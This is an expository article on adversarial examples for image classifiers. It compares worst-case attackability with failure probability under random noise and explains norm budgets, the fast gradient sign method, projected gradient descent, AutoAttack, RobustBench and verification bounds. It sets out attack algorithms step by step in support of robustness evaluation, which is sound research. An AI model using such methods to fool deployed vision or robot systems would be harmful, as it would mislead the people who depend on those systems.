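# Adversarial perturbations within a norm ball: when a classifier can be attacked yet withstands random noise

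## The two questions asked of a perturbed input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input, chosen because it makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Random noise also changes the input, but it isn't chosen for its effect on the classifier. A neural network that classifies images may label a photograph correctly under thousands of random disturbances and still mislabel it after one chosen change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first described such changes more than a decade ago, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count them among the persistent failures of machine learning.

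### Images, perturbations and norms

To a classifier, an image is a vector x of d numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The classifier f computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest. This divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the returned class changes. An additive perturbation is a vector δ of d numbers, and the perturbed image is x + δ.

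A norm measures the size of δ, and several norms are in use. A toy image of three grey pixels might have values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and a perturbation δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02).

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.
- The L2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03.
- The maximum norm, or L-infinity, is the largest single change: 0.02.

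The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and its radius ε is the budget. In the maximum norm, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε (a square in two dimensions). In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) call the maximum norm the most popular choice for images and treat it as a rough proxy for what people can see. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value shift by up to eight steps. The three-pixel δ above fits within 8/255 in the L2 and maximum norms but exceeds it in L1, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified.

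The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm of a perturbation can differ more as d grows. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with the same maximum norm as shifting a single value by that much. The Euclidean norm is about 1.74 when all the values shift and about 0.03 when only one does.

The norm and budget are part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the budget is small enough for the true label to stay the same everywhere in the ball. If a picture of a cat could become a picture of a dog within the budget, a changed answer might be correct.

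### Existence and probability

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, so f(x) = y. The input is attackable if

there exists a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

A single such δ makes the input attackable. Equivalently, x is attackable when its smallest adversarial perturbation, the least change in the stated norm that makes the classifier wrong on x, fits within the budget. Raina and Gales define attackability this way but use two thresholds. In their experiments, an image is attackable if its smallest adversarial perturbation is below 0.05 and robust only if it is above 0.39, so images in the wide range between are neither, a category that does not exist with a single budget.

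The other question needs an extra ingredient, a distribution μ from which the noise comes. The failure probability of x is

p(x) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ drawn from μ.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write this as an integral. Let s be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The classifier fails where s is zero or more, and the failure probability p(x) is the probability that μ places on that region. One of their examples of μ is uniform noise in a norm ball. The probabilistic robustness of x is 1 − p(x), which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *PRBench* to compare training methods.

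Both properties depend on the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make explicit in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Attackability depends on the distance from x to the nearest point of this error set, while the failure probability depends on how much of the noise lands inside it. A classifier can therefore be attacked yet withstand random noise when the error set comes close to x but contains little of the noise.

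Webb and colleagues argue that volume is more useful to know for many applications. Their example is a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that has no errors near any input, so the manufacturer learns very little from discovering that an error exists, but can compare a failure probability with an acceptable level of risk. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, takes the same position for systems in benign environments and leaves the worst case to security work. *RoMA* (2021), which presents a method for measuring robustness to random perturbations, makes the same distinction.

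How much rare errors matter depends on how δ arises. If a sensor produces it and μ is a fair description of the sensor, errors that are rare under μ will also be rare in practice. If an opponent chooses δ, μ is irrelevant, because the opponent will use the rare error every time. Even the sensor case requires knowing μ, which is often unknown. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for that situation.

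### From one input to a whole model

Attackability and failure probability belong to single inputs. To say something about a model, one has to combine them over a test set.

For attacks, the usual summary is robust accuracy, ideally the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every δ in the ball. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice no known method scales. Published figures therefore give the share of inputs that stay correct under a stated attack. This is an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a stronger attack might cause errors on more inputs, and an input that any attack within the ball has caused to be misclassified cannot count as robust. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that when an attack on a single image runs out of time without success, an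 adversarial example may still exist.

For noise, the natural summary is the average failure probability p(x) over the test inputs. A model is unstable under noise if this average exceeds a stated tolerance. Some researchers instead count the inputs for which p(x) stays below a threshold κ. Mu and Lim prefer the average, arguing that κ is another arbitrary setting and makes fair comparison difficult.

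The choice of measure can change which model scores better. Suppose two models correctly label the same 100 test images before any perturbation. Model A errs on half of the ball around one image and nowhere in the other 99 balls. Model B errs on 0.5% of the ball around every image. With uniform noise in the ball, both have an average failure probability of 0.5%, but Model A's robust accuracy is 99% and Model B's is zero. If κ is 1%, Model B scores higher, with 100 images under the threshold against Model A's 99.

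### A thin strip of errors

A two-dimensional example shows how an attack and a noise test can give different results. Let an image have two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them. The maximum-norm ball of budget ε is the square in which a and b both lie between −ε and ε. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere in this square except in a thin vertical strip along the right edge, where a lies between 0.998ε and ε.

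The strip is 0.002ε wide and the square is 2ε wide, so the strip covers 0.1% of the area. The point at the centre is attackable because raising the first pixel by 0.999ε fools the classifier. Uniform noise from the square causes an error with probability 0.001. A tester who draws 1,000 perturbations uniformly from the square has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of missing the strip every time and finding no errors.

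If the strip moves inwards, to run from a = 0.1ε to a = 0.102ε, the smallest adversarial perturbation shrinks by a factor of ten. The failure probability is still 0.001 and the tester's chance of missing the strip is still 0.37, so the noise test cannot detect the change.

If n independent random draws produce no failures, the failure probability p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The chance of n draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. In the strip example, 1,000 draws without a failure give a bound of 0.003, above the true value of 0.001. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes about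 3,000 such draws, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

A thousand random draws around one image bound that image's failure probability. Spreading the draws over a thousand randomly selected images, one each, instead bounds the average failure probability across images and gives almost no information about any particular image.

When some draws fail, Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test, which computes the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate equaled the tolerance. With no failures, this probability is the (1 − p)ⁿ above. In their example, two errors in 30 draws do not support a failure rate of 1% or less.

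Plain sampling needs too many samples when errors are very rare, so Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting. It starts with ordinary random perturbations and ranks them by s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. It keeps the fraction with the highest s, say a tenth, replenishes the sample with copies of these, and moves the copies at random while keeping s from falling below the level already reached. It repeats this until s reaches zero. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so an event with a chance of one in a million takes about six rounds at a tenth each. If the running estimate falls below a preset floor, the procedure stops and returns zero, so a result of zero again does not show that no error exists.

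### What follows from what

If the noise never leaves the ball, a correctly labelled input with a positive failure probability must be attackable, because some of the perturbations that μ can produce cause errors and all of them fit within the budget. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) states the contrapositive, that the failure probability is zero if none of the perturbations that the noise can produce is adversarial. A single observed failure therefore proves that the input is attackable, since the failing draw is itself a successful attack. The converse does not hold, because an attackable input can still have a failure probability of zero.

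Likewise, a whole model's ideal robust accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy under noise in the ball, because every test input that is correctly classified and not attackable contributes a full 1 to that average. Mu and Lim prove this inequality for certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out every adversarial example in the ball. Robust accuracy estimated only from failed attacks may be too high, so the inequality is not guaranteed to hold for it.

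The converse fails. In the earlier example of the strip between 0.1ε and 0.102ε, noise that shifts each pixel by exactly +ε or −ε always lands on a corner of the square, so the failure probability is zero even though the point is attackable. With uniform noise, the failure probability is positive if the scores vary continuously and a wrong class strictly wins at some point in the ball, because that class also wins in a small region around the point. But this probability may be only 10⁻⁵⁰, which is lower than any tolerance that anyone would set and too small for any feasible number of draws to find the region.

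When noise can leave the ball, a classifier can also withstand every attack within the ball but fail under random noise. If the classifier in the two-pixel example is right wherever a is below 1.5ε and wrong beyond that, no perturbation within the budget reaches the boundary, so the point is not attackable. But uniform noise from a square three times as wide as the ball crosses the boundary a quarter of the time.

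Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve error to each value, usually moves an input outside the cube that an attack searches. Ford and colleagues calculate that in 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value typically has a Euclidean length of about 5.54. No point of the 8/255 cube is more than 1.74 from its centre, so at these settings an attack test and a noise test hardly ever use the same images.

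### A warning about words

The literature has no settled vocabulary. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the failure probability both "probabilistic vulnerability" and "attack success probability", although the perturbations are drawn from a density and need no attacker. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* calls the same sort of quantity a robustness metric, even though a higher value means a less robust network. Zhang and colleagues use "stability" in a sense from learning theory, for how little a trained model depends on any single training example.

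"Instability" is the word most likely to mislead, because authors use it for both of the properties above. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the two properties separately, using the Euclidean ball of radius ε around x for both. Its experiments find that real image classifiers can have one property without the other.

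- A classifier f is ε-stable at x if f(x + s) = f(x) for all s with ‖s‖ ≤ ε. Otherwise it is ε-unstable at x.
- Given a probability distribution μ on perturbations in the ball, f is ε-stable at x with confidence υ if P(f(x + s) = f(x)) ≥ υ for s drawn from μ.

At a correctly labelled input, "ε-unstable" means attackable by a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, and "ε-stable with confidence υ" means that the failure probability is at most 1 − υ. A classifier can be both at the same input. The strip example, with the square in place of the Euclidean ball, is ε-unstable and ε-stable with confidence 0.999. This confidence is a property of the classifier and the noise, and doesn't depend on any test. The 95% in the 3/n rule describes how far a tester can trust a finite number of draws.

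## The fast gradient sign attack and the limit on each pixel

The earliest work on adversarial perturbations of deep image networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that fooled the network. It set no limit on the perturbation's overall size or on the change to each pixel. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a limit on each pixel and justified it by the way image files store colour.

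### The search for the nearest error

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image to x that a network would put in a chosen wrong class l. In symbols, they tried to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The exact problem is hard, so they replaced the condition on the class with a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), where the loss is small when the network confidently answers l. A large c may keep δ too short to change the answer, while lowering c lets δ grow until the answer flips. They ran L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, for a series of values of c. The result is only an approximation, because a neural network's loss has many local minima and a shorter δ may also cause the error.

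"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported faint adversarial perturbations for every image and network tested. AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, labelled every picture in one perturbed set "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per colour value, equivalent to less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

The same paper compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. One small network made no errors on its training images. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%. With 784 pixels, the Euclidean lengths are 28 times these figures, or about 1.6 for the perturbations and 2.8 and 8.4 for the noise, so the larger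 noise was about five times as long as the perturbations.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling rarely hits. They compared the errors to the rational numbers, which lie close to every real number yet have a total length of zero. They said they did not know how common the errors were.

### A cap taken from the image file

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the limited precision of stored images. An image file with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of δ is smaller than that in magnitude, the sensor or file records x and x + δ as the same image, and a classifier for well-separated classes should give both the same label. This condition limits the maximum norm of δ.

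Rounding is a good reason to make the ball a cube. It acts on each value separately, so the real-valued images that round to the same file fill a cube around it, with a half-width of 1/510. A Euclidean ball would miss the cube's corners or extend beyond its faces.

Limited pixel precision is a poor argument for the budgets that researchers later used. An image file can store a change of eight steps, so precision doesn't explain why a classifier should ignore a change of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues stayed close to the argument only on ImageNet, where their ε of 0.007 matched the smallest bit of the image after the network's rescaling. On MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 steps, and relied instead on a judgement about what the picture means, reasoning that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink and that people can still read the perturbed digits.

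Attacks can still work when the changes are as small as the pixel precision, though. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes each value by at most 1/255.

### Deriving the sign step

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value, and answers correctly when the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score by

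w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

The attacker wants this sum as low as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each term contains only one δᵢ and each δᵢ has its own cap, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. A positive weight calls for δᵢ = −ε and a negative weight for δᵢ = +ε. The best attack is therefore δ = −ε sign(w), and it lowers the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

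An input with score s > 0 withstands every perturbation in the ball exactly when s is greater than ε‖w‖₁.

The attack can shift the score more when the image has more values, even if the limit ε on each value stays the same. If the weights have an average magnitude m and the image has d values, the shift is εmd. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003, and changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.96. The shift is this large only because the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight. With random signs, most of the terms cancel.

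A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss J (the quantity that training reduces, and which is high when the network is wrong) is approximately linear:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·g, where g is the gradient of J with respect to the input.

The attacker now wants to maximise the sum δ·g, and the same reasoning gives δ = ε sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method. It uses one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step, whereas the 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly for each image.

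Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to separate 3s from 7s. With a limit of 0.25 on each pixel, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, the step finds the worst perturbation within the limit, so no allowed perturbation could have made the classifier get the remaining 1% wrong. At the same limit, a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For this network, the step only approximates the worst perturbation, so the images it still classified correctly may be attackable. Later attacks take many smaller steps for this reason.

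They took the success of such a crude step as their main evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. They also followed a digit along the sign direction and found that the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, with the wrong answer persisting over a wide range of ε. They concluded that errors fill broad, connected regions rather than finely scattered pockets. The evidence is good for the direction they followed, but it doesn't show how much of the ball the errors occupy. A broad region that begins near the edge of the ball can be as hard to hit at random as many tiny, scattered ones.

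### The dual norm

The L1 norm of w appeared in the derivation because the limit on δ was the maximum norm. Other limits on δ bring in other norms of w. Write ‖δ‖ₚ for the norm that raises absolute changes to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root, so that p = 1 and p = 2 give the L1 and Euclidean norms and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. Then the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is

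ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and for a fixed Euclidean length, w·δ is greatest when δ points along w. The L1 and maximum norms are dual to each other. Under an L1 limit, changing value i by one unit changes the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker puts the whole change into the value with the largest |wᵢ|.

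The table shows the best perturbation for raising a score with w = (6, −2, 3) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit on δ | Best perturbation | In the example | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | ε sign(w) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | ε‖w‖₁ = 1.1 |
| Euclidean norm | εw/‖w‖₂ | (0.086, −0.029, 0.043) | ε‖w‖₂ = 0.7 |
| L1 norm | all of ε on the largest weight | (0.1, 0, 0) | ε‖w‖∞ = 0.6 |

A budget of 0.1 is much tighter in L1 than in the maximum norm, so the last column should not be read as a ranking of attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), which applies these attacks to networks that choose actions, corrects for this by raising the other two budgets to the size of a full sign perturbation, which is ε√d in the Euclidean norm and εd in L1. In the example these budgets are 0.17 and 0.3, the shifts become 1.21 and 1.8, and the order reverses. Under this correction the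 maximum-norm attack can never produce a larger shift than the other two, because the enlarged Euclidean and L1 balls both contain the whole cube. Whether networks appear weaker under one norm than another therefore depends partly on how the budgets are matched.

The rule also gives the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is s/‖w‖_q for a linear score s with weights w. *DeepFool* (2015) is an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. It replaces the network with a linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes.

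### Lengths inside the cube

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the corners of the cube lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d ≈ 1.74 from the original image. A point drawn uniformly from the cube is only about 1.00 away, because the average of δᵢ² is ε²/3, which makes the typical length ε√(d/3).

The length of uniform random noise hardly varies in so many dimensions, and more than 99% of draws have a length between 0.97 and 1.03. The sign step goes to a corner of the norm ball, changing every pixel by the full budget, unless some entry of the gradient is exactly zero or a pixel is already near black or white. With the same budget, the attack's perturbations are therefore about 1.7 times as long as those in a uniform noise test.

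Some of the gap between attack and noise results could come from the sign step's extra length. Adding +ε or −ε to each value at random controls for this, because it produces a corner of the cube with the same length as the sign step but a random direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used both uniform and random-sign noise when they tested whether training on noise protects a network.

### How well the other reasons hold up

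After storage, the most common reason for using the maximum norm is that it limits how much any pixel can change. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.73. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives almost exactly the same length. In the maximum norm, the first change has size 1 and the second has size 8/255. The maximum norm matches human perception here, since a white dot on a dark background is much easier to spot than a 3% change in brightness.

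The 2014 paper does not show that the maximum norm matches human perception in general. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) cites it for the view that the maximum norm measures human perceptibility better than the Euclidean norm does, but the 2014 argument is about storage and does not compare the two norms using human viewers. The maximum norm also does not depend on a perturbation's pattern, so a uniform tint and a fine grain of the same amplitude have the same size. Carlini and Wagner declined to choose a best metric, writing that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

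They did report that a 2016 chapter by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, *Adversarial perturbations of deep neural networks*, calls the maximum norm the optimal metric. A slide in a lecture from the same year that covers the chapter, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), points to a likely reason. It shows three perturbations, each with a Euclidean length of 3.96. One changes the true class of the image, a random one leaves the class unchanged, and the third turns the image into something that belongs to no class. The slide describes 3.96 as small and 7 as typical.

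Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 7. A Euclidean budget of 7 would also let an attacker switch 49 pixels from blank to full ink, which is enough to redraw part of a digit, and a classifier that changed its answer might then be right. A cap of 0.25 on each pixel rules this out. This seems to be the best argument for the maximum norm at large budgets, though it depends on classes that differ by high-contrast strokes.

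Researchers also like the limit on each pixel because it's easy to interpret. "Eight steps out of 255" means the same for an image of any size, while the Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every value by eight steps grows from 1.74 on CIFAR-10 to 12.2 on a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Averaging other norms over the image removes most of this advantage. Szegedy and colleagues used a root-mean-square distortion, and *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), on classifiers of tissue images, expresses its L1 limit as a mean absolute difference and its L0 limit as the proportion of pixels changed. Limits in the maximum norm can still be compared only when the scale of the pixel values is known. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1, but on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 isn't comparable with 0.1 on pixels that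 run from 0 to 1.

A limit on each pixel also makes an attack easier to program. An attack that takes several steps can leave the ball and must return to it after each one. For the maximum norm, it clips each value separately. With ε = 0.031, a proposed δ of (0.05, −0.01, 0.04) becomes (0.031, −0.01, 0.031), and the same operation can keep every pixel between 0 and 1. For a Euclidean ball, the attack shrinks δ by multiplying it by a single number, which is just as easy unless the pixels must also stay in range. For an L1 ball, it must subtract a common amount λ from every absolute change, set any negative result to zero, and find the λ that meets the limit. With an L1 limit of 0.05, λ is 0.02 and the same δ becomes (0.03, 0, 0.02). This also runs quickly, so the maximum norm simplifies the programming more than it shortens the running time.

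The dual-norm rule gives a formula for the best step under every limit in the table, so having such a formula is no reason to favour the maximum norm. The sign step differs from the others in using the full cap even where the gradient is tiny. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, and notes that this variant doesn't limit the change to each pixel and can produce larger local differences.

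### What the other limits model

A maximum-norm limit suits errors that have a separate bound for each value, such as rounding error or variation within a sensor element's stated tolerance. It lets an attacker change every pixel, but none by more than the limit.

A bound on the Euclidean norm limits the total energy of the change δ. The norm stays small when many values change slightly, and it treats all directions alike because rotating δ doesn't change its length. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every value also has no preferred direction, which makes this the natural norm for comparing an attack with such noise. However, the bound only weakly limits local damage, as the white pixel shows.

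An L1 limit caps the total change across all coordinates. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) contrasts it with the maximum norm, which limits each coordinate independently. The L1 limit suits an attacker who is constrained by the total amount of change but can distribute it anywhere, and it tends to produce perturbations concentrated on a few values.

L0 is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. (It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count the same.) It suits dead pixels, a scratch on a lens or an attacker who controls a few sensor elements. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, because they see little sense in an attacker who could alter one colour plane but not another. An L0 limit of one pixel permits the white dot but not a faint tint over the image, while the cube of 8/255 permits the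 tint but not the dot. A network that resists one of these attackers may therefore not resist the other, and its success against the first is only weak evidence about the second.

### The cap in 2026

The maximum norm is still the usual starting point, even in fields far from image classification. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) studies models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. It limits the perturbation to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and reports results for budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, an attack cuts the success of one such model, OpenVLA-7B, on simulated tasks from 95% to under 5%. That budget lets each pixel value change by up to sixteen steps, far more than the storage argument covers, so the convention is now used where its original justification doesn't apply.

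Some researchers now combine limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, observe that most work has used the maximum and Euclidean norms. They study attacks with an L1 budget B and add a cap c on every value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, with x + δ still a valid image.

With c = 1 the cap has no effect and the set is the ordinary L1 ball within the pixel range, while a budget B of at least cd makes the L1 limit irrelevant and leaves the standard cube. Between these extremes, the best attack on a linear score changes the values with the largest weights by c each until the budget runs out. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues set B = 4, which is enough for four values to change from 0 to 1 or for about 127 to change by 8/255. Reaching a corner of the standard cube, where every value changes by 8/255, would require a total change of about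 96.

They ran three L1 attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network, and tightened the cap until an attack dropped below 95% of its uncapped success. In all 18 cases, the attack could keep at least 95% of that success with a cap of 32/255 or less, and the median attack kept 97%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. L1 attacks therefore tend to produce concentrated perturbations but can succeed without them, at least against these networks. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more, and no single cap suited every model. The cap also has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation lowered attack success by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not compensate by changing other values.

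Shirian and Vadaei apply a similar pair of limits to ten robust model-dataset combinations. They limit the average change to 4/255 per value and cap individual changes at around 12/255, with the cap varying from place to place. At a typical cap, only about a third of the values can change by the full amount. Steering the perturbation towards regions where the correct class's score is most sensitive raises attack success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three other methods under the same limits. A specialised L1 attack did even better in a separate comparison.

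In tests by Shirian and colleagues, an L1 attack against a vision transformer on ImageNet succeeded on 63.5% of images without a per-pixel cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed in the uncapped test, so adding a cap can't increase the true share of attackable images. The uncapped search must therefore have missed successful perturbations for at least 3.75% of the images. They attribute such reversals to the optimiser, which has limited computing time and searches a different space when the constraint changes. The choice of limit therefore affects both which perturbations count and how easily an attack finds them.

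## RobustBench: counting attackable images

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so it can fail on an image that is still attackable. Researchers therefore run longer searches to count a model's attackable test images, and many compare their results on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain. Its budgets have become standard. In the maximum norm, they are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The attacker knows the model completely, including its weights.

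### Projected gradient descent

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem and the designer's problem into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ; x + δ, y) ].

θ is the network's weights, J is the loss, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The attacker solves the inner problem, looking for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. In adversarial training, the designer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low. To test a finished model, we hold θ fixed and search only for the inner maximum.

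Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent approximates it (and, despite the name, climbs the loss). It has four steps:

1. Draw a random starting δ uniformly from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ and add α sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
3. Clip every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε.
4. Clip every value of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1.

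The attack then repeats steps 2 to 4, typically tens of times. Suppose three pixels have values of 5, 120 and 250 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and α is 2. The random start is δ = (3, −6, 1), and the gradient's signs stay at (−, −, +). The first update gives (1, −8, 3). The second gives (−1, −10, 5), which the clip to the ball changes to (−1, −8, 5). The third gives (−3, −8, 7) after the same clip, but 250 + 7 exceeds the maximum pixel value of 255, so the last entry is reduced to 5.

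The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima. A search from one starting point may stop at a maximum where the classifier is still correct, while a search from another finds a misclassified input.

Testers check the returned class as well as the loss, because a high loss does not always mean an error. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. On a ten-class problem, any error has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), but an error is certain only when the loss is above ln 10 (about 2.30). Between these values, the answer may be right or wrong.

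If the attack code doesn't correctly clip perturbations to the norm ball, the whole count is invalid. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents attack code that let perturbations reach 160/255 when the stated budget was 8/255. The defence kept some of its robustness when the attack stayed within the budget.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

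Projected gradient descent has settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack (2020) to need no such tuning. Talluri reports in *AUTO-ART* (2026) that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

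RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

The first is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. The second is the same search with a different loss, which divides the gap between the right class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the three highest scores are 8, 5 and 2, with the right class first, the ratio is 3/6. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the ratio nor the classifier's answers, but it brings the probability of the right class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes, while the second loss still gives the attack a direction.

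The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's scores closer to a wrong answer.

The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model, which Carmon and colleagues published in 2019, labels 46 of them correctly. Ordinary projected gradient descent leaves 29 standing. AutoAttack's first component breaks 19 of the 46, leaving 27, and its second breaks one more. At least three images that survived the ordinary attack were therefore attackable. (On the full test set, with all four attacks, the model keeps 59.53%.)

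AutoAttack can miss errors too. Talluri cites a later method, the Margin Decomposition attack, that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves an image attackable but a failed one proves nothing, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A simple verifier takes the range of each pixel value inside the ball and computes a range for every later quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation in the ball can cause an error. But the ranges tend to be too wide, because the calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, v − v is always zero, but if v lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the ranges gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. So failing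 to find a proof doesn't show that the image is attackable.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack succeeds on 30 of those 90, a verifier proves 35 safe, and the other 25 remain undecided. The true robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. Croce and colleagues publish only the upper bound, which they consider typically much closer to the truth. Verified figures are often far below this upper bound, especially for networks not trained with verification in mind. The lower bound also depends on the verifier's software being correct, and Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

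### Defences that hid their gradients

For several years, researchers reported high robust accuracy for new defences, and later attacks reduced it to almost nothing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced many of these failures to defences that made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. The paper's attacks broke seven defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, one of them only partially.

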